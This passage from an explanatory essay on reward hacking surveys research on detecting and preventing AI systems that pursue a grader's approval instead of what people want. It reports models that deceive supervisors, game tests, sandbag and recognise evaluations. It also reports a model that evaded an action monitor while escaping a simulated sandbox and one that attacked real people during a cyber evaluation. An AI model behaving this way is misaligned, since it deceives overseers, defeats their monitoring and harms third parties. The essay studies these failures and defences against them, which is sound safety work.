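| Sick patient, hospital A, portable scanner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Healthy patient, hospital B, fixed scanner | No | No | No |
| Sick patient, hospital B, fixed scanner | Yes | No | No |
| Healthy patient, hospital A, fixed scanner | No | Yes | No |

All three networks pass the top two rows, which resemble the training data. If the network answers "no" to the sick patient from hospital B, something is wrong. Testers who had thought only of the printed name would then erase it from every image, which would not help if the network was recognising the scanner. The last row distinguishes the two, but hospital A has no fixed scanner, so someone would have to suspect the scanner before going to the trouble of bringing one in.

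A test case with two possible results can at best halve the list of candidate targets. If the system behaves consistently, three cases could therefore separate eight candidates, and ten could separate about a thousand. These numbers include only candidates that somebody has listed.

Some cases that would distinguish the intended target from a wrong one are also too dangerous to stage. Testers can't safely give a capable system a real opportunity to seize the computer that records its reward, so they simulate the opportunity, and the system may notice that it is simulated. Even a complete set of cases would leave the ambiguities that Armstrong and Mindermann proved, unless testers assume that the system acts fairly sensibly on its beliefs.

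### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A language model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want. A tester could tell them apart by writing in the prompt that the grader rewards something else, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues collected, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 also treated the stated conflict between users and grader as a test, and submitted code in the style users preferred.

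Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, a technique called *synthetic document finetuning*. The documents include memos, news articles and training manuals, written as though some claim were true. They describe what a party prefers but never show an AI acting on that preference, because the model might simply imitate what it was shown.

An early version of the method, which changed a model's beliefs about one party at a time, failed. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law required list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops in Python. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal was to help users might assume that users share the grader's tastes.

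The final version sets two parties against each other. It makes two copies of a model and trains each on about 9,000 documents. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, while the other learns the reverse. Let R₁ and R₂ be the rates at which the two copies use comprehensions. The researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move:

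Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

A positive Δ means the model follows the grader over users, and a negative Δ means the reverse. In the correction test, the apple-buying assistant's belief was changed to check whether it was at fault. Here the researchers plant false beliefs so that the model's response reveals its attitude.

The researchers tested the method by training three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the rate of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the copy whose grader liked them and the copy whose users did. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader's preferences. The researchers attribute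 this to weak training, since the original model already tended to favour the grader. That is plausible, but the measurement may have failed instead.

They then tested four checkpoints (saved stages of a training run) from reinforcement learning that improved o3's capabilities without any safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three aspects of coding style, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law), and two directions. EU law served as a control because it has little to do with how a model writes code.

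Later checkpoints of o3 sided more with the grader against each of the other parties, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Preferences among those other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that o3 had become more responsive to graders rather than to authorities in general. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets.

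The task about promises also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and completing the work. This time, the documents described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when it believed the reverse |
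|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the formula above, Δ is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one, so swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 and 68, respectively. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It predicted that the grader would run tests and fail an honest answer, described its plan as "explicit deception", and carried it out. A similar gap appeared in a task where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

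The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at nearly the same 87% rate before it saw any documents. Most of the effect therefore came from the other condition, in which the model behaved honestly because it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this could do very well on an honesty test if it knew what the test was for.

Højmark and colleagues also tried two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with editable tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Nothing in the documents mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

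The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers had to revise their documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably. A new model could show no gap either because it does not seek reward or because the documents failed to change its beliefs. Models also recalled the documents unevenly. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader preferred single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones, so it had no conflict to resolve.

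A model could also treat what OpenAI's grader rewards as better evidence of what the company wants than what its leaders announce. It would then side with the grader because it was trying to do what the developers wanted. The results on quotation marks and loops can be read this way, though the transcript about deception is hard to read this way. The method also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified.

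*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* contains a dispute about whether models adapt to graders at all. One side complains that Claude Opus readily agrees that its user dislikes work that only looks successful, yet keeps producing it. On this view, the model is following an urge rather than trying to satisfy the user or even to fool a careless judge. The reply cites the contrastive experiments as evidence that models do adapt to what they think a grader wants. Both could be right, since the experiments did not include Opus.

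### Auditing a model with a planted goal

The contrastive method requires investigators to already suspect a particular target, in this case the grader. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a wrong target without being told what to look for. Its researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. They first taught it about a list of invented biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. It also exploited others that training had never rewarded, as one would expect if it had learned a general aim.

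Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three of them could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the data, probing the model's internal features and getting it to behave in revealing ways. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

With so few teams, this is weak evidence about how much each kind of access helps. The game was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data contained documents describing the biases. Anyone who found them had a strong clue to the goal. There might be no such documents for a goal that emerged during ordinary reinforcement learning.

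Anthropic reports that methods from the game informed its later audits of production models. It has released a similar model built on Llama 3.3 70B, along with the training data, so that other researchers can practise on it. In December 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a different auditing game that tested ten ways of detecting *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on tests. The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from ordinary ones.

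### Asking a system what it knows

An audit would be much simpler if the system answered questions truthfully. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why it is hard to train a system to do this. They consider a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm that searches for actions leading to predictions people like. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras.

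In the main example of "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a system guards a diamond in a vault. One plan locks the door, while another lets a thief take the diamond but leaves the camera showing a picture of it. To predict the picture correctly, the model may have to represent what is happening in the vault, including the fact that the diamond is gone, which the picture doesn't show. The title's "latent knowledge" is this information inside the model.

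Suppose the designers train a second network, the *reporter*, to read the model's internal state and answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the correct answers for training. The designers hope for a *direct translator*, which reports what the model has represented, but they may get a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compare the two.

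| What the model predicts | What the camera will show | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond disappears and someone fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

If people label only cases they can judge correctly, the two reporters get the same score. If a faked picture sometimes fools them, the human simulator matches their labels better, just as the button press predicted User2's labels better than the strawberry did. Giving the labellers more time or better tools would reduce their mistakes, but a reporter could learn to simulate the better-informed labellers.

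*Prizes for ELK proposals* uses Bayes nets to describe the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator. A Bayes net is a diagram of how variables influence one another, with a probability attached to each influence. The model has one such net and the person has another. A direct translator maps the hidden parts of the model's net, such as the diamond's location, onto the matching parts of the person's. A human simulator translates only the observations, here the picture, and infers everything else as the person would, so it doesn't need the model's information about where the diamond is.

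In the table, the direct translator's answers change with the predicted reality even when the picture stays the same, so designers could try to favour it by giving extra reward to reporters whose answers vary more or are harder to predict. The Alignment Research Center found a counterexample, in which the reporter uses details of the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible. If a person who saw the picture would allow a 1% chance that it was fake, this reporter would answer "no" about 1% of the time, so its answers would vary without revealing which diamonds had gone.

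*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later proposal from the Alignment Research Center, proposes a way to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which someone tampers with the camera or substitutes a fake. Designers would first explain why the model normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond, then flag any case where it makes the same prediction for a different reason. This would catch kinds of tampering that nobody had listed in advance, but it might also flag a harmless novelty, such as a new lock.

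### Reading beliefs and goals from the inside

Researchers have meanwhile looked for particular concepts inside language models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Write h for this list. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results,

score = w · h + b,

and researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high when a concept is present and low when it is absent. *Steering* changes the activations instead of reading them, by adding a multiple of some direction v:

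h ← h + αv.

A probe can show that a model contains information, while steering can show whether the information affects what the model does.

Højmark and colleagues recount that a monitor of the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit. That difference and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders both grew during training. When researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell.

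The fall in reward suggests that the model had been using the representation to score well. But steering can also disrupt a model's work in general, so researchers would need to compare the result with that of equally strong steering in unrelated directions. An honest model might also use the representation, for example to format its answer so that a grader can read it. It is therefore much easier to find the concept of a grader inside a model than to show that the grader's approval is the model's target.

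*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* illustrates the problem of interpretation. It derives a direction in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, by contrasting statements that a script would verify the answer with statements that a human would evaluate it. Steering towards the script made the model more Machiavellian and more inclined to violent actions, and steering towards the human had the opposite effect. The paper expresses fair confidence in these results but uncertainty about what they mean. The model may have learned in training that automated graders tolerate bad behaviour, or the direction may capture something broader, such as the absence of people.

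Probes have a version of the reporter's problem, since someone must label their training examples. If people label scenes by whether they think the diamond is there, a probe may find the model's representation of what people think. Researchers can reduce this risk by building scenes where they know whether the diamond is there but an ordinary observer would not, much as testers could secretly mark organic oranges. The probe may still fail in cases where the researchers don't know the answer either.

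### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave as its testers want and return to other aims afterwards. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model might appear aligned, or deliberately underperform, to improve its chances of deployment or avoid further training. The paper found that linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, so the model represented the difference internally.

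Newer models often write about the possibility that they are being evaluated. AISI described its tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

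A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. But suppose, hypothetically, that a model misbehaves in half of the runs in which it does not suspect a test and in none of the others. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of them. If it suspects a test in 10% of ordinary runs, it will misbehave in 45% of them.

To use test results, testers need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Cheema calls a model *evaluation-invariant* if it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, and Anthropic asks this of its Claude models. Anthropic's audits suggest that its models are not fully invariant. The audits linked a choice to awareness of a test in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, and in a larger share for later models. Steering a model away from its representation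 of a test, and comparing its behaviour with and without the steering, would show the effect of this awareness more directly.

According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests so often that Apollo Research did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The post adds that a later model, Mythos, recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any trace of this in its written reasoning.

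Written reasoning may become a poorer guide to motives in other ways too. When AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out their working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. Earlier models had reached only about 6 minutes. A model with this ability could do more of its planning without writing it down. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they do it without instructions. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

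If tests before release are unreliable, developers can keep watching for a wrong target while a system is in use. AISI tested a monitor that saw only a model's actions as the model tried to break out of a simulated restricted environment. In the most weakly protected version of the environment, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening,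 some faster than they had expected.

A model's motives can also be harder to judge when it suspects it is being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which compromises software to reach the people who use it, against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, as it had in the original incident, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

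This looks partly like an error of belief, since someone who thinks a target is imaginary may mean no harm. But lack of information cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also attacked frequently in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It may not have considered whether anyone would be harmed while it was working, as with the models that METR questioned about their cheating.

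Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating an attack in the recreated situations as important evidence of an alignment failure, even though the targets there really were simulated. The model correctly concluded that they were simulated, but its reasons were bad. In the original incident, the same kind of reasoning had accompanied an attack on real people.

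## How can the mismatch be prevented?

Testing can reveal a wrong target only after training has produced it, so researchers have also looked for ways to prevent the mismatch. Some proposals tie the reward to the state of the world itself, so that a system gets no reward for fooling a camera. Others keep the system unsure about what people meant, so that it asks or holds back. Still others change the training that gives a system its target.

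### Diamonds and pictures of diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves around a small grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

In one version of the grid, the agent can change the reward rule. Two squares set the rewards for a rock and a diamond, and stepping on either square flips its number between +1 and −1. The numbers start out wrong, so the agent is rewarded for rocks and penalized for diamonds, but a user on the grid corrects them if the agent passes by. In another version, the rule is fixed but depends on a camera that sees only four squares near the agent. The agent can tape a small picture of a diamond over part of the lens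 by stepping on a certain square. Everitt and colleagues call changing the numbers *reward function tampering* and taping up pictures *input tampering*.

One approach is to design agents that have no reason to tamper with their reward, because a sufficiently capable agent would probably get past most defences meant to keep it out of the special squares. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to tamper if it can tamper and doing so would raise its reward. Designers can check for this by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and tracing the paths from the agent's actions to its reward. If no path runs through the reward rule, the agent has no reason to change the rule. If a path does, the agent may have a reason, but the diagram alone can't establish that.

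An ordinary agent scores each future state by the rule that will apply by then, so it can gain by changing the rule. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that an agent score all future states by the rule that applies now. Write S_t for the state at time t and Θ_t for the rule at that time. At step k, the agent then maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; Θ_t).

Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation*. The agent cannot influence Θ_k, because the rule is already in place when it acts. But if the rule changes later, the agent will start to pursue something else, and how it behaves now depends on whether it takes that change into account. The table assumes one diamond, two rocks and a goal area with room for all three.

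| Agent | What it does | Reward it receives per step at the end | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses the current rule and plans for its own later change of aim | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses the current rule and ignores any later change of aim | Passes the user, who corrects the numbers, and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

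The agent that avoids the user resembles Turner's robot guarding its reward button. It protects its rule from both accidents and correction. The agent in the last row plans as if its current aim will never change, so it has no reason to avoid the user or seek them out.

This result assumes that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the rule itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that both assumptions can fail. For instance, if people or other machines can read an agent's reward rule, the agent may rewrite the rule to convince them that it will cooperate.

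*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports an experiment on a similar grid, where the agent could change the rule by pushing words around. The ordinary agent soon learned to tamper and received more reward. The agent that used the current rule did not tamper, and did much better at collecting diamonds. Such an agent must be able to look up the rule, which Byrnes's learner cannot do. The design also leaves any mistake in the rule uncorrected, so a robot arm that used the current rule about the height of a block's underside would still flip the block.

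### Rewarding what the agent believes

Using the current rule does not stop the agent from taping pictures to its lens, because the pictures falsify the rule's information without changing the rule. One solution is to calculate the reward from everything the agent has done and seen. On the grid with the camera, a *history-based* reward function could reward the agent only if it steps up once, moves right, then stops. That path pushes the diamond into the goal area, and an agent that left the path to fetch a picture would lose its reward.

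Everitt and colleagues prove that such a reward exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But designers who could write out the right path could program the agent to follow it. They would prefer to reward the agent for finishing the task and let it find its own way there, but that kind of reward is much harder to write. History-based rewards also cannot prevent reward function tampering in general, because the original rule cannot penalise the agent once another rule has replaced it.

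*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a different solution, based on how people avoid fooling themselves. Hibbard cares about his dogs' happiness. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

An agent could do the same in two steps. From its history h of actions and observations, it infers the most probable model q of its environment. It then calculates its utility from what the model implies about the hidden state z of the world:

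u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

Suppose a diamond in the goal area is worth 1 and the probability that one is there, according to the model, is 30%. The utility is then 0.3. If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens, the camera shows a diamond, but the agent's history also includes the taping. In the model, the taped picture explains the new image, so the probability remains 30% and the agent gains nothing. Similarly, holding paper in front of the magic box would not change such an agent's belief about the number on the box.

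Hibbard supports the proposal with two simple examples but acknowledges that they do not prove it for a broad class of agents. Everitt and colleagues analyse it more generally under the name *belief-based rewards*. The reward function directly takes as input the agent's *belief state*, which might be the internal state of a network that predicts what the camera will show next.

The belief state must contain the facts that matter. On the grid, the agent can clear its lens by trying to add a fifth picture, which makes the real squares visible again. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps a network predict future images. If the pictures could never come off, the real diamonds would not affect what the camera showed, and the network might not represent them.

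The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. Suppose the network represents 90% confidence that a diamond is real as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function bases the reward on the first number. After more training, the network might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), and the reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. Everitt and colleagues have the agent plan as though its present network will stay in place, so that it has no reason to cause such changes. They assume that the reward rule is fixed and that the network affects the world only through the agent's actions.

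That keeps the relation between beliefs and the world stable, but someone still has to work out what the beliefs mean. A reward function that learned to read beliefs from human labels might, like the reporter in the vault example, detect only what a person watching the camera would believe. Taped pictures would then earn reward again. Hibbard suggests specifying what matters with text, images and other descriptions, which the agent matches to structures in its learned model. He accepts that a description may match nothing in that model, which is a form of Wentworth's pointers problem.

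Combining a belief-based reward with the current-rule design removes the motive for both kinds of tampering if the assumptions hold, but designers still need a good specification. This also depends on the agent maximising what its designers built it to maximise. A trained network may have acquired some other target, as the agent that ran past the coin did.

### Learning what the person wants

A more radical approach gives the machine no fixed reward rule. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine treats what the person says and does as evidence about the reward. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell all worked on three papers that developed the idea: *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, *The Off-Switch Game* and *Inverse Reward Design*. An episode of AXRP (2021),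 a podcast on AI safety, covers all three.

*The Off-Switch Game* explains why a machine that is unsure what people want might let them switch it off. Suppose a plan is worth either 10 or −10 to a person, and the machine considers both equally likely. Carrying out the plan immediately is worth 0 on average. If the machine lets the person decide first, and the person knows whether the plan is good, it goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 5 on average. A machine that is certain the plan is good expects no benefit from waiting.

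*Inverse Reward Design* treats a written reward as evidence of what its designers wanted. They wrote it with certain situations in mind, so the machine infers which goals would make the reward sensible in those situations. When it encounters something the designers did not consider, it can be cautious instead of following the reward as written.

Everitt and colleagues include these machines under what they call *direct learning*. On their grid, a direct learner that trusts the user visits the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are what matters and collects them. It cannot tamper with the true reward, because that depends on what the user wants and not on anything stored on the grid. It can still influence the evidence about what the user wants, but under assumptions like those for the current-rule agent, its only reason to do so is to make the evidence more informative. This is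 usually desirable, but it could also give the learner a reason to interrogate the user by force.

The machine also needs a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. A common assumption is that people choose each option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so they are more likely to choose better options. If diamonds are worth 1 to the user and rocks −1, the user picks a diamond over a rock about 88% of the time. If the values are reversed, the user picks the diamond only about 12% of the time. Seeing the user pick the diamond therefore multiplies the odds that the user wants diamonds rather than rocks by about 7.4.

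If the machine had already pushed the rock out of reach, the user's choice would provide no evidence, but the formula would still multiply the odds by 7.4. Everitt and colleagues raise this as a general difficulty, since the formula does not describe evidence the agent has tampered with. The machine cannot learn a better formula from experience alone, because it never observes the true reward. Its designers have to supply one, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

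*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* describes a related danger in systems that learn their reward from people while trying to maximise it. People can correct the reward as the system discovers exploits, but the system can also increase its reward by influencing their feedback. For example, if rocks are easier to collect than diamonds, the system could persuade the user to ask for rocks.

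One way to prevent this is to have the agent pursue the reward the user *would* have chosen if the agent had followed some harmless fixed policy. On the grid, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. Persuading the user to ask for rocks then doesn't help the agent, because the user would have asked for diamonds without the persuasion. But the agent has to learn enough about the user to predict that choice, and it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

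### Asking, and staying close to approved examples

The AI that learned about strawberries could ask whether its designers meant strawberries or things that people take for strawberries. Arbital calls this *ambiguity identification* and warns that the AI must not ask by trying out an example, since any plastic strawberry that fooled User2 would seem acceptable. The AI should instead describe the plastic strawberry, or show it from several angles as a hypothetical case, and ask whether it would count.

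Describing the case tells people what they would otherwise have missed. However, an AI can still distort their answer by choosing which cases to describe and how to describe them. Dandekar and colleagues changed raters' preferences with one short video. The AI also has to notice the ambiguity, which it may not do if it has considered only one reading.

An AI with what Arbital calls *conservatism* looks for plans as similar as possible to the ones people have approved. This approach does not depend on asking people questions. If the strawberries in training always came from one supermarket, the AI buys the same brand there instead of making plastic strawberries or sending a robot to press the button.

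An AI that stays close to approved examples misses better methods and may be unable to act at all if the supermarket closes. Designers also have to define similarity. A plastic strawberry looks much like the approved ones in a photograph, but it differs in where it came from and what it is made of. If the AI compares only images, staying close to approved examples will not exclude the fake.

### Remedies that limit the agent

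Cohen and colleagues review five remedies for agents that intervene in their own reward: inverse reinforcement learning, myopia, risk aversion, imitation learning and quantilization. Cohen explains his concerns about them on Hear This Idea.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a goal from recordings of what people do, and assistance games build on it. Cohen worries that these recordings are ambiguous in the same way as rewards. People may have been trying to achieve good things in the world, but their actions also reliably caused recordings of human-like behaviour to appear on the machine. An agent that concluded that their goal was to produce such recordings would seize the machine and keep entering them. Cohen thinks an agent might find this interpretation less plausible from the start than the corresponding one about reward, but he does not rely on that possibility.

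A *myopic* agent cares only about rewards in the near future. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent that plans for the next hour taking over the world, but such an agent might do something smaller. If a clock determines when the hour ends, and the agent could break the clock in an hour and a half, the agent may be able to extend the period it cares about. Designers should therefore ask how long it would take to break the clock rather than to take over the world.

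Cohen has proposed sealing the agent in a room with the person who rewards it, and having it maximize only the reward it gets before the door opens. The agent could flatter or mislead that person, but would gain nothing from changing the world outside. It can learn from all its earlier sessions without trying to increase its reward in later ones. Its usefulness is limited by what the person can understand and carry out of the room.

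*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval. An overseer judges each step partly by where it seems likely to lead, but the system gets no credit for how later steps turn out. This discourages multi-step plans that earn high reward in ways people cannot detect. However, the reward also depends on the overseer's foresight, so a step that only looks promising can earn as much as one that is promising.

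A *risk-averse* agent considers several models of the world and judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible model predicts. In the earlier example of an agent that could fool a camera, honest work always earned 0.6, while fooling the camera earned 0 if reward depended on the world. A risk-averse agent compares these worst outcomes and works honestly, even if it is 99% sure that reward depends on the camera.

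Such an agent may find every unfamiliar plan too risky, so Cohen's design lets a human mentor act whenever all the options look bad. The agent learns that the mentor's actions are safe and eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Its degree of pessimism determines whether it does better and whether it stays safe. If it discards any hypothesis whose odds fall below one to a million, then by the earlier arithmetic it would drop the strawberry hypothesis at User2's fifth slip, and pessimism would no longer protect it. Cohen praises a neural-network version by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, and thinks it plausible that a larger one could be safe and superhuman.

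Cohen would most like people to use *imitation learning*, in which an AI predicts what a human would do and does that. No human has taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an obvious mistake. Some researchers dispute that imitation is safe, but Cohen worries that people will not be satisfied with it, because an imitator is not designed to outperform the humans it copies.

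*Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed, lies between imitating a person and maximising reward. The system chooses at random from the best fraction f of the things a person might do, as measured by reward. This multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/f. If f is 10%, the system takes an action that a person would take once in a million times at most once in 100,000 times.

The protection depends on accurate imitation. Even a good predictor can't predict with complete certainty what someone will do in a new situation, so it may give a probability of one in a million to an action that no human would ever take. If that action has the highest predicted reward, a system that chooses from the best trillionth of possible actions will take it every time, as a maximiser would, because the action's probability more than fills that trillionth. Cohen suggests an imitator that leaves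 some probability unassigned when it is uncertain and asks for another demonstration.

### Training on the cases that matter

Changing the training can influence the target itself. A few misplaced coins in training did much to correct the CoinRun agent, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains that a small share of cases separating the intended goal from other goals is not always enough.

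In one task that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of mazes and finding it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns 0.99 on average, while one that always finds the cheese earns 1. Training never finds a perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible score, it may produce the mouse that runs to the corner. More generally, the researchers prove that a policy pursuing the wrong goal can still count as good enough if the cases where the two goals call for different behavior are no more common in training than the shortfall that training tolerates.

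They therefore use a different training objective. The *regret* of a policy π in a maze θ is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the average return and the maximum is over all policies π′. In *minimax-regret* training, an adversary looks for mazes where the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on those. The mouse that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a regret of 1 when the cheese is elsewhere within reach. The adversary therefore keeps moving the cheese until the mouse learns to look for it. An adversary that only tried to make the mouse fail might choose mazes where nobody could reach the cheese, which would teach it nothing.

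In theory, any policy within ε of the best possible result against this adversary is also within ε of the best return on any mix of mazes, so goal misgeneralisation cannot lower its return by more than ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared practical versions of the method with ordinary training on randomly chosen mazes.

| Task | Wrong goal that usually works in training | Separating cases needed in ordinary training |
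|---|---|---|
| Find cheese that is usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Find cheese that is usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Collect keys and use them to open chests | Collect as many keys as possible | About 10% |

In the maze with the corner, every version of regret-based training worked when 1% of mazes were separating cases. The most advanced version also edited mazes and had access to the best possible score in each one. It was robust in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was a separating case.

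Normally, nobody knows the best possible score, so the more realistic versions used the highest score the agent had achieved in a maze, which can be far too low. In the task with keys, separating mazes had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent seldom reached a high score by chance. Its estimated regret therefore stayed low, the adversary ignored those mazes, and the version that edited mazes did worse than ordinary training.

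Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that regret-based training also assumes a way to create the separating cases and a correct reward in each one. The cheese example meets both assumptions, but the strawberry example does not. The reward process gives reward when a robot presses the button with no strawberry on the pedestal, so an AI that pursued strawberries would have high regret by that measure. An adversary that searched for high regret would then train it to press the button. The method can therefore teach a system to prefer cheese to corners, but not to prefer strawberries to whatever delivers its reward.

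### Improving the graders

Better grading would make the reward correct in more cases, as Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger grader did. Developers can also combine a grader with automatic checks and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) objects that this combination is just another imperfect reward function. The model may learn to write reasoning that the monitor misreads, and training will reinforce this whenever it earns more reward.

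*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) looks for the grader's weaknesses. It trains one model, the Hacker, to exploit the reward and another, the Auditor, to detect the exploits. The study covers three kinds of exploit: flattering users, writing overlong answers and gaming code tests.

When the Hacker learned one kind of exploit, it also used another more often. Training only on code gaming raised its rate of flattery from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training only on flattery raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The Auditor's skill transferred less well, as measured by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random honest answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Transfer between flattery and overlong answers gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from code gaming gave only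 0.55 to 0.62.

Even so, applying the method with an Auditor trained on flattery reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. This is useful, but the model still gamed nearly half of the tasks. Developers evidently need examples of each main kind of exploit, and they may not have examples of those a more capable model will discover.

### Asking for the exploit during training

If developers cannot remove every loophole, they may be able to change what a model learns from using one. In *inoculation prompting*, they request or explicitly permit the unwanted behaviour during training. This gives the model a reason for the behaviour that is absent in ordinary use, when the request or permission is left out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) credits the technique to two 2025 papers, one by Wichers and colleagues and one by Tan and colleagues.

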